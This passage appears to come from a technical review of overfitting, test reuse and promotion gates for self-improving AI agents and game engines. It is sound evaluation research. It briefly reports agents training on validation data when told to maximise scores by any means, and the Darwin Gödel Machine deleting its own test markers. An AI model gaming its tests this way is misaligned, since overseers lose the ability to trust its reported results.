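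These slopes are the best evidence against adaptive overfitting. If later models had gained their advantage by fitting the original images, they should have lost part of it on new ones, and the slope would have been below 1. The drops probably have another cause, which Recht and colleagues suggest is the models' sensitivity to tiny differences in how the new images were chosen. In the notation of the first section, the new tests came from a slightly different distribution Q, on which V was lower for every model.

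Several features of this research may have limited overfitting, including the number of possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case gain is smaller when each case has many possible classes, because a random guess is seldom right and reveals less. Bertran and colleagues also cite the tendency of competing models to make similar predictions. A thousand similar models give a researcher far fewer distinct chances to fit the test than a thousand random lists of predictions do.

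The way people use leaderboards may also help limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder themselves. Kaggle also limits how often participants may resubmit, and participants know that the private score decides who wins.

### Solutions that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested a further explanation, that successful methods are usually short enough to describe in a few words. The argument goes back to a result by Dwork and colleagues. If everything that a model owes to the test data fits into b bits, the data can have led to at most 2^b different models. A statistical correction for 2^b candidates then covers all of them, however adaptive the search was. For M possible descriptions and n test cases, with probability 1 − δ, every score is within

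√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of its true value.

The experiments used Claude Opus agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An explorer agent trained models and received their validation scores. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text). A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

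With 32 tokens, the fresh agent matched the explorer's result to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The prompts carried information, because an agent with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. For a language model with about 30 non-default settings, performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8.

This is evidence that the methods were simple, but the formula gives only a weak guarantee. For 32-token prompts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, it allows an error of about 20 points. The guarantee also applies to the fresh agent's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and note that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although real prompts come from a much smaller set.

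Restricting the feedback gave a stronger guarantee. In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far, as in a Ladder without a minimum step. The search stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements. On all eight tasks, the agents did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories, so with 5,000 cases the scores are accurate to within 4.7 points. A tighter formula for classification lowered this margin to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and checkpoint. The measured validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

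With a limit of seven improvements, a 5-point guarantee would need only about 8,100 test cases even for 1,000 submissions, compared with about 350,000 for the original Ladder. But the loop has to stop or move to a new test after the seventh promotion.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They let the explorer read the validation data, told it to maximise the validation score by any means, and in several tasks made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents began training on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The fresh agents, working from 128-token prompts, failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

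The test is therefore good at catching blatant overfitting but less useful for the smaller gaps common in harness evolution, because it allows a 5% shortfall. At 90% accuracy, up to 4.5 points of overfitting can go unnoticed.

### The Two-Gate rule

The compression argument works after the fact, by asking whether a solution turned out to be simple. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a promotion rule that limits complexity in advance. Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

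- The error on a validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in any validation score and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The changed system stays within a family of predictors that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data, and whose capacity is at most K.

Capacity means the VC dimension, which is the largest number of yes-or-no cases for which the family contains a predictor matching each possible pattern of answers. The margin includes 2ε because the candidate may look better than it is by up to ε, and the incumbent may look worse than it is by up to ε. If the measured improvement exceeds 2ε + τ, the true improvement must be at least τ.

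This holds with high probability for every accepted change in the run, however many times the system reuses the same validation set, because ε covers the whole family of candidates at once, including those the proposer designs in response to earlier results. Each promotion removes at least τ from the true error, so the number of promotions is limited. A system that starts with a true error of 40% and has τ set at 2 percentage points can have at most 20 promotions.

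The drawback is that ε can be large, at roughly √(K/n) for n validation cases. On the coin-toss benchmark, the proposer can write any list of 100 answers, so the family has a capacity of 100. With 100 questions, ε is about 100 points, and the gate rejects every change. That is correct for coin tosses, but the gate would also block useful changes to a real harness. If the loop can edit only a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, again with a vocabulary of 100,000, an ε of 5 points would require about 2.3 million test cases by the formula for short descriptions. The gate would still require a measured gain of more than 10 points.

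A designer could shrink the family by allowing only a fixed menu of changes, such as a choice among tools and time limits, but this is harder for a loop that writes code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical measures of capacity may be loose or hard to maintain as changes accumulate. They also warn that limiting each version separately does not limit the combined family of versions the loop could reach. Xu's limit on lines added per round has this weakness as a capacity control, because the harness can keep growing.

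The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues require that the gate stay fixed or that every change to it preserve the same limit on capacity. The Darwin Gödel Machine deleted its own markers, which shows why this requirement matters for agents that can edit the code around their tests.

### When an automated loop loses this protection

The record from Kaggle and ImageNet is most reassuring for loops that resemble those settings, with thousands of test cases, little feedback to the proposer beyond a score, and a small number of simple changes. Many harness loops differ on all three points.

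Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, far fewer than the 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases in Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks. With only 89 cases, their guaranteed limit on overfitting after seven improvements in 50 attempts rises from 4.7 points to about 35. The loop won't necessarily overfit by that much, but the theory can no longer rule it out.

The proposer in a harness loop also gets more information than a Kaggle participant, since it usually reads full records of the search tasks rather than just a score. The majority-vote attack should be useless on open-ended coding tasks, which have so many possible answers that random guessing would reveal almost nothing. But a proposer that can read why an attempt failed doesn't need to guess. Bertran and colleagues found serious overfitting when their agents could inspect individual validation cases, although they had also pushed the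 agents to exploit those cases.

The size of the difference being judged also matters. The rebuilt image tests compared models whose accuracy differed widely, and the models kept their ranking. A promotion gate often has to judge a gain of 1 or 2 points. In the photo competition, Blum and Hardt compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on 8,400 private cases. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from it. A benchmark can therefore rank very different systems correctly but be too noisy to show whether a small edit helped.

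The compression argument is also weaker for a harness that grows by one patch per round. If a fresh agent could reproduce such a harness's performance from a short description, that would be some evidence that the performance does not depend on memorised cases. None of the harness experiments described above included this check.

Short descriptions do not protect against shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. The LiveMath shortcut fits in one sentence, which a fresh agent could easily follow. The guarantees from the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Two-Gate rule have the same limit, because they all concern V, the expected score on tasks from the benchmark's own distribution. They also assume that the system learns about the hidden cases only through the feedback. A language model whose training data included the benchmark has another source of information, as Opus 4.8 may have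 had with ALFWorld.

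## Tests drawn afresh: CoinRun, Procgen and two proposals of 2026

The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit what a system can learn from hidden cases that the evaluator reuses. If the evaluator can easily produce new cases, it is simpler to draw a new test for every round.

### Why a fresh draw works

Suppose a system can pass 60% of cases of a given kind and has also memorised the answers to 50 fixed ones. It scores 100% on those 50. The evaluator then freezes the system and draws 400 new cases. The memorised answers do not help, so the expected score is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 points. The chance of scoring even 70% is less than one in 10,000.

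This works because the system was final before the cases existed, so nothing in it can depend on them. In the notation of the first section, the scores of a frozen system A on n new cases are independent draws with mean V(A). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

P(|score − V(A)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

About 740 new cases are enough for an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the system or the number of earlier rounds. For a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, the Two-Gate rule needed about 2.3 million reused cases for the same margin, because its guarantee had to cover every prompt the loop could have written.

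The protection lasts for one use. Once the proposer has read the results, the 400 cases become part of the search set, and the next round needs new ones. The draw must also be unpredictable, because if the evaluator always gave the generator the same starting numbers, a loop with access to the generator could produce the test in advance.

### Selection, cost and the generator

Even on fresh cases, a candidate can win by luck when the gate picks the best of several. Testing the winner alone on another 400 newly drawn cases removes that luck from its score.

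On a fixed test, a lucky incumbent keeps its high score. If the gate instead reruns the incumbent on new cases every round, the luck lasts only until the next draw, and the reported curve stops rising by chance. A greedy gate still promotes about half of all useless changes, however.

Rerunning the incumbent is also the most efficient way to get a precise comparison. If candidate and incumbent attempt the same 400 new cases and their results differ on a fifth of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Using the incumbent's score from an earlier draw instead raises the standard error to about 3.5 points. Running both systems on 400 new cases in each of 100 rounds would take 80,000 runs and 40,000 different cases. A program can easily generate 40,000 game levels, but for realistic software repairs someone has to find each fault and write tests for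 it.

The generator sets a further limit, because a system that exploits a regularity in it will do well on every draw.

### CoinRun: how many levels an agent needs

In 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had used for training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure how much overfitting this practice hid. The agent starts at the left of a level and tries to avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from one of about four billion numbers, called seeds.

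They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. All agents had the same amount of training. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Training levels solved (%) | New levels solved (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with a simpler network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
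| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. Its training score was slightly higher than that of an agent trained on unlimited levels, so anyone choosing by training score alone would have picked the worse agent.

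The number of levels needed varied with the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, the simpler network still had a gap of nearly 12 points. In a maze game, agents had a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 mazes and 5.5 points after 32,000, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. These figures do not carry over directly to harness loops, because the CoinRun agents learned from scratch by adjusting a network's weights, while a harness loop edits the code around a model that already has a great deal of knowledge. But none of the harness experiments described earlier used more than a few hundred search tasks.

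CoinRun also shows the limits of testing on generated levels. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that only runs right and jumps over obstacles scores the same as one that looks for the coin. Even a million new levels would not distinguish the two agents unless a few of them put the coin somewhere else.

### Procgen: sixteen generators, then four more

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the variety acts as a curriculum, with agents learning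 skills on easier levels that help them on harder ones.

One experiment followed the usual practice of the time by having the agent play the same levels in the same order in every attempt, moving on only after it finished each one. In most games the agent became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though its training runs had shown steady progress.

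A NeurIPS 2020 competition addressed the generator problem more directly. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers created four new games to evaluate entries. New levels of a known game test whether an agent has learned that game, while new games also test whether the training method works outside the 16 games on which participants developed it. An evaluator could test a harness loop the same way by adding tasks from a generator that the loop has never encountered.

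### Altered tasks for language-model agents

Realistic office or programming tasks are hard to generate from a seed, so researchers often alter existing ones. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires long sequences of steps in several software applications. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversations or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed needed information, added irrelevant information or inserted something false. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the task was still solvable.

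The twelve combinations gave 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark. All ten models did worse on both.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original (%) | APEX-Agents, altered (%) | Toolathlon, original (%) | Toolathlon, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
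| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents but lost 41 points, nearly half of that score, when the information was imperfect. With 25 tasks, each is worth 4 points, so chance could explain a few points of the drop but hardly all of it. Someone choosing a model by its original score would have picked DeepSeek-V4-Flash over GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better with imperfect information.

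The drops do not measure overfitting, because a task with a missing figure or a false tool description is harder even for an agent that has never seen the benchmark. To detect overfitting in a self-improving loop, an evaluator would have to run the initial and evolved harnesses on both versions of the benchmark and compare the gains, as CHASE does when it changes the format of OfficeQA.

Changes that preserve meaning give a cleaner test, and the results so far are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) generated variants of school mathematics problems and found that stronger models coped well with rewording that kept the meaning, although every model lost accuracy under some kind of change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents and found that most models recovered well from tool errors, but that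 sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Its explanation is that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step can take it further off course.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) applies seeded generation to self-improving agents. It builds each text-based game task from a game, a difficulty and a seed. The program creates the held-out tasks first and rejects any search task that duplicates one of them. *SelfImprove-Bench* counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks that the agent never saw while improving. It classifies a gain confined to the search tasks as task fitting. An agent could raise V on one game and still show little self-improvement by this definition.

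### A private test as an incentive

These tests can measure only the skills for which the evaluator has tasks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether keeping the tasks private could encourage a developer to work on other skills too. They model testing as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will select tasks and compute the score, the developer builds a model, and the evaluator then selects the tasks and publishes the result. The evaluator wants high average performance on everything users need, but knows only some of the relevant tasks.

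If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such list, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. They then consider an evaluator who draws one task at random from a private set after the developer has finished. In that case, the developer does best by maximising its expected score over all the tasks it thinks might come up.

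An example with four skills shows how this could help. Suppose that users need all four equally, the evaluator can test only two, and a developer who spends a share x of its effort on a skill scores √x on it. With a published test, the developer divides its effort between the two tested skills and scores 71% on each, but averages only 35% over all four. With a private test, a developer who thinks that any of the four might come up spreads its effort evenly and scores 50% on each. This lowers its test score but raises the average for users from 35% to 50%.

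The improvement relies on the developer overestimating the evaluator. If the developer guessed that the private set covered only two skills, it would behave as it did with the published test. The theorem reflects this by limiting society's loss to

4B × d,

where B is the largest possible difference in performance on a task, and d is the distance between the developer's beliefs and users' needs, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing once d reaches 0.25. In the example, a developer who expects only two of the four skills has a d of 0.5.

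A score from a single task is also very noisy. If scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, a test of k tasks has a standard error of about 30/√k points, or 3 points for 100 tasks. But Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. In their formula, the limit on the loss after t rounds is proportional to

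kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 10,000 possible tasks and 100 per test, this fraction reaches 50% after 100 rounds. With ten per test it reaches only 9%, but the standard error of each score rises to about 9.5 points. The formula treats the developer's initial beliefs as equivalent to N observations, so a developer with weaker beliefs would adapt sooner.

Drawing new tasks from the same distribution does not stop this learning. The developer eventually discovers which skills never come up, however many new tasks the evaluator writes for the others. Truong and colleagues therefore add a correction step, in which the evaluator uses failure reports from users or audits of coverage to find neglected areas and include them. If the evaluator revises a share ρ of its task distribution in each round, their recommended number of tasks is

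k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. With N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, this comes to about ten.

A test of ten tasks would have a standard error of almost 10 points, which is too large to decide whether to promote a change worth 2 points. The formula gives such a small number of tasks because it adds the variance of the score, a squared quantity, directly to the loss from the developer's learning, so an error of 10 points adds only 0.01 to the total. An evaluator running a promotion gate would have to give noise much more weight.

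Truong and colleagues also simulated the game, using the results of 48 language models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark to define eight skills, four of which the evaluator could test. Under the private test, a simulated developer who knew about all eight and had enough tasks of its own came close to the best result for society. Revealing more tasks per round made the developer specialise faster, and correcting the task distribution reversed the trend. No real developer took part, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs like these are hard to measure, that private tests are harder for the public to audit, and that evaluators are slow to adopt new tasks. By their count, the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

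In a self-improving loop, the proposer takes the developer's place. Telling it to expect unfamiliar tasks, as Xu did, may lead it to suggest more general edits. But the gate promotes candidates based on their results on the evaluator's tasks, so an edit that helps only with an untested skill gains no advantage.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A loop can also run out of useful feedback because its test has become too easy. Alex Iacob argues in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge announcement of his team's work, that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve along with the agent. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors.

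The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing an agent that does a task, such as a coder, an evaluator, such as a code reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits them both. The search proceeds as follows:

1. It freezes the current evaluator.
2. Until the next checkpoint, it either edits a promising workspace to create a new one or tests an existing agent on one task and records a pass or fail. The frozen evaluator judges the work wherever the score depends on a judge.
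3. At the checkpoint, it compares the evaluator with challengers from the archive on an anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code reviewers, these are patches already labelled as acceptable or not.
4. The contender with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy becomes the evaluator. The old one stays in a tie.
5. If the evaluator has changed, the search deletes every score that depended on the old one, keeps the scores from fixed tests, and ranks the archive again.

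When the budget runs out, the search returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate, which is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution for S successes and F failures. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 64%, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 73%, so a short lucky run isn't enough to win.

Iacob and colleagues describe the rule as promoting a challenger only when they are fairly sure that it is better. The rule is less strict than that, because it compares two lower limits rather than testing the difference in accuracy. An incumbent that is right on 40 of 50 examples (80%) has a lower limit of about 69%, and a challenger that is right on 78 of 100 (78%) has a lower limit of about 70%. The challenger would replace the incumbent despite its lower accuracy, because the search had tested it on more examples.

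Deleting old scores can add a lot of computation, since the search may need to judge earlier work again. Checkpoints therefore come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With the budget of 12,288 evaluations used in most of the main runs, this schedule limits the rechecking to about 24,600 scores. A checkpoint after every evaluation could require rechecking about 75 million.

### What the search gained

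The baseline was a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The table gives the best Red Queen agent in each domain.

| Domain | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 28 held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | 166 held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
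| Olympiad proofs | Mean grade from three AI graders, 0 to 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Training a simulated robot | Height reached in a jumping test, metres | 0.306 | 0.365 |

The coding results are weak evidence. The scores are 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE, a gain of 7.1 points, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot, a gain of 1.8. If the two agents' results differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard errors of these gains are about 8.5 and 3.5 points, larger than the gains themselves. Each figure also comes from one search.

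The DeepSWE records also give reason to doubt the explanation. The search replaced its code reviewer eleven times, but only three of those replacements came before it produced the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues say such reviewers give the search almost no signal. Better judging therefore can't explain much of the coder's lead. The meta-agent may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared.

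The evidence from paper writing is stronger. In an ablation with a fixed reviewer, the writer got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer distinguish good writers from better ones. In the main experiment, Red Queen writers clearly beat the baseline when a panel of four reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but excluding that reviewer, the best Red Queen writer still had an acceptance rate of 44%, against 26% for the baseline. The search for that writer used about five times as many tokens as the search for the baseline writer. A Red Queen writer found with about as many tokens as the baseline reached 42% with the same three reviewers. No human expert judged the papers, so the result shows that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some that did not guide their search.

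Iacob and colleagues also used the changes of reviewer to correct a bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted these at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the Red Queen search collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. According to the anchor, half of the human papers deserved acceptance, so the two rates were close partly because the reviewer was too strict with human work. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer.

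In the robot experiment, agents wrote reward functions for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The search later made the task itself harder by adding obstacles and then widening them. The final test was jumping, which the search had never used. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without. If the obstacles made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

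### Comparing scores when the test moves

Suppose an agent scores 60% on one test, and a later version scores 45% on a harder one. These scores alone cannot show whether the agent improved. If the old version scores 35% on the harder test, the new version is 10 points better on that test. The Red Queen search similarly judges old work again with the new evaluator. This keeps the ranking consistent within a period but does not produce a single scale for the whole run.

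A fixed anchor can supply that scale for some parts of the system. The coder is always scored on the same executable tests, and reviewers and graders on the same labelled examples, so their scores remain comparable throughout the run. Writers and provers have no such anchor. Iacob and colleagues can identify the best writer under each reviewer but not the best writer of the whole run, so they need an outside panel to compare the winners.

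The ranking in the proof results depended on which graders were on the panel. The best Red Queen prover had a mean grade of 4.33 from three graders, ahead of 4.07 for IMO25, a hand-built system. One of the graders had evolved alongside the prover and helped to shape it. The other two gave the prover 4.03 and IMO25 4.08, so the prover's lead came entirely from the grader that evolved with it. Even with all three graders, IMO25 earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs against 48.3%.

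*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a fixed test split to evaluate agents that write computer-checked proofs, while the benchmark that guides the search becomes harder as the agents improve. The solve rate on the test split rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% for the best later one. Two agents evolved on a fixed benchmark of 76 tasks both scored lower than that. But the researchers also used the test split to identify the strongest agent, so the 45.1% includes some luck from selection. Testing that agent on newly drawn problems would have removed this effect.

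The Red Queen anchor has a related weakness. The meta-agent never sees the results on it, but every checkpoint uses the same examples to choose an evaluator. The paper-reviewing experiment had only 100 of them, so the evaluators can overfit to them as agents can to a fixed benchmark. Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to distinctions already present in its labels. New labelled examples at each checkpoint would address the overfitting, but they would require more human judgements.

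## Game engines promoted by match results: AlphaGo Zero and Stockfish

The rules of chess and Go determine the winner without human judges, so developers can generate as many new results as a promotion gate needs by having two versions of a program play each other. Researchers can therefore use games to study promotion thresholds largely separately from the problem of reused test cases.

### AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate

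AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three parallel processes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The best neural network so far plays games against itself. A training process adjusts a second copy of the network to fit those games and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. An evaluator then plays each checkpoint against the best network for 400 games. A checkpoint that wins more than 55% of them becomes the new best network and plays the next training games against itself. Silver and colleagues set the 55% threshold "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

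Go games with this scoring cannot end in a draw, so an equally strong checkpoint should win an average of 200 of the 400 games, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. To pass, the checkpoint needs at least 221 wins, about two standard deviations above the mean, which it would get about 2% of the time. The table compares this gate with a greedy one and with the less strict gate of KataGo, a later Go program. KataGo's candidates need at least 100 wins in 200 games, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

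| True win rate against the incumbent (%) | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate (%) | Passes a greedy gate, 400 games (%) | Passes KataGo's gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.002 | 2 | 9 |
| 48 | 0.2 | 20 | 31 |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 53 |
| 52 | 10 | 77 | 74 |
| 55 | 48 | 97 | 93 |
| 60 | 98 | 100 | 99.8 |

AlphaGo Zero's main training runs had 700,000 and 3.1 million steps, producing about 700 and 3,100 checkpoints. If every checkpoint had been exactly as strong as the incumbent, the gate would still have promoted about 14 in the shorter run and 63 in the longer one. The real networks were improving quickly, so most promotions were probably genuine. Replacing a network with an equal one does no harm in itself, but treating the promotion as progress is a mistake. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, a 55% win rate corresponds to a 35-point lead. Adding up the winning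 margins from 14 lucky promotions would therefore give a false gain of about 500 points.

The gate also rejects most small improvements. A checkpoint that would win 52% of games in the long run passes only about one time in ten. This mattered little for AlphaGo Zero because training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed. Ten successive checkpoints of that strength would have about a 67% chance of at least one promotion. In most of the harness loops described earlier, each round starts again from the incumbent, so a rejected edit is lost unless the proposer suggests it again.

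The 2% figure assumes 400 independent games. In these matches, both networks always chose the move that their search had explored most, so games could differ only through randomness within the search, such as random rotations of the board. If many games followed the same course and the 400 gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, an equally strong checkpoint would pass about 15% of the time.

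Testing took little computation compared with training. At 400 games per checkpoint, the shorter run needed about 280,000 test games, equal to 6% of the 4.9 million games that the program played to produce training data.

### Programs that dropped the gate

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the gate in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. The latest network always plays the training games, whatever its strength. They say only that AlphaZero "simply maintains a single neural network that is updated continually", without waiting for an iteration to finish. They do not describe the gate as harmful or report testing its removal.

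AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero from the shorter run by 60 games to 40. The match shows that a program can become extremely strong without a promotion gate. It cannot isolate the gate's effect, because the score is two standard errors from even and AlphaZero's training also used twice as many positions per step.

Self-play training may need a gate less than harness editing does. Each step changes the network slightly, and if the network starts to play badly, the next games provide evidence of its mistakes. The harness that GPT-5.6 Luna evolved without a gate had no such correction, and its faults accumulated.

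*SAI* (2019) describes training a program for Go on a small board under two promotion rules. One run promoted every new network automatically. Another saved ten networks per generation, played each against the previous generation's network and promoted the best. This "weak gating" sets no minimum standard, so it promotes one of the ten even when none is better than the previous network.

### Why a match needs a rule for stopping early

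A fixed 400-game match wastes games when one side is clearly stronger. The gate in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) therefore stops the match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lies entirely above or below 50%. It also stops the match, without a promotion, once the interval is less than 10 percentage points wide. The paper acknowledges that this does not give exactly 95% confidence. Such an interval is valid only if it is checked once, after a fixed number of games, and each extra check is another chance for a lucky lead to end the match. With ten evenly spaced checks, the probability of wrongly declaring a difference between equal players rises from 5% to about 19%.

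The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The tester chooses two precise hypotheses, for example H₀, that the candidate wins 50% of games, and H₁, that it wins 55%. After every game, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far under H₁ divided by their probability under H₀. Without draws, a win multiplies this ratio by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Testers usually work with the ratio's logarithm, the LLR, which rises by 0.095 after a win and falls by 0.105 after a loss.

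Suppose that the candidate passes when the ratio reaches a limit A. Every sequence of games that ends in a pass is then about A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up all such sequences, however long they are, gives

P(pass | H₁) ≈ A × P(pass | H₀).

If the tester wants a 95% chance of passing under H₁ and a 5% chance under H₀, then A = 0.95/0.05 = 19. The candidate passes when the LLR reaches ln 19 = 2.94. The same argument for rejection gives a ratio of 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the candidate fails when the LLR falls to −2.94. The match continues while the LLR is between these limits. The equation is approximate because the last game may push the ratio slightly past 19, but the chance of passing under H₀ cannot exceed 1/19, or 5.3%.

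The limits depend only on the error rates. A tester who accepted a 10% chance of missing a true gain would set them at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The tester can check after every game because the argument covers sequences of every length. The PACE gate relies on e-processes, which extend the same idea.

In the example, the SPRT needs about 530 games on average when either hypothesis is true, while a fixed-length match with the same error rates needs about 1,080.

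### How Stockfish tests a change

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a public system called Fishtest. Volunteers lend their computers to play the test games, and the developers report that the system can use tens of thousands of processor cores. Each candidate is the current program with one change. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks contributors to submit each idea separately, so that a useless change cannot pass because it was tested together with a good one.

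Each game starts from a position in a collection of openings, which adds the variety that AlphaGo Zero's matches had to get from the search. The two versions play every opening twice, with colours reversed. Two strong engines would draw most of their games from balanced openings, and a draw gives little evidence of which is better. In the forum discussion *Do you test engines with or without using a book?* (2021), one participant suggested that very unbalanced openings would keep the share of draws near 50%, and Stockfish now uses such openings.

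Reversing the colours prevents the unbalanced openings from adding noise. If an opening gives White a winning advantage, each version should win once, and the pair ends level. Fishtest therefore counts pairs of games instead of single games. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, sorting pairs into five outcomes, from two losses to two wins, saves a substantial number of games. The page also describes a check that flags volunteers' computers with unusual results.

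A June 2026 change to how Stockfish learns from good moves during a search shows how many games pairing saves. The results are in *Dev Builds » 20260606-0805* (2026), part of the developers' notes that the website Next Chess Move publishes for each version. In fast games, the candidate won 56,104, lost 55,525 and drew 108,083, a score of 50.13% with a draw counted as half a win. Treating the games as independent gives a standard error of 0.076 percentage points. Using the counts of paired results reduces it to 0.054, and it would take about twice as many independent games to reach the same precision.

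### The current settings

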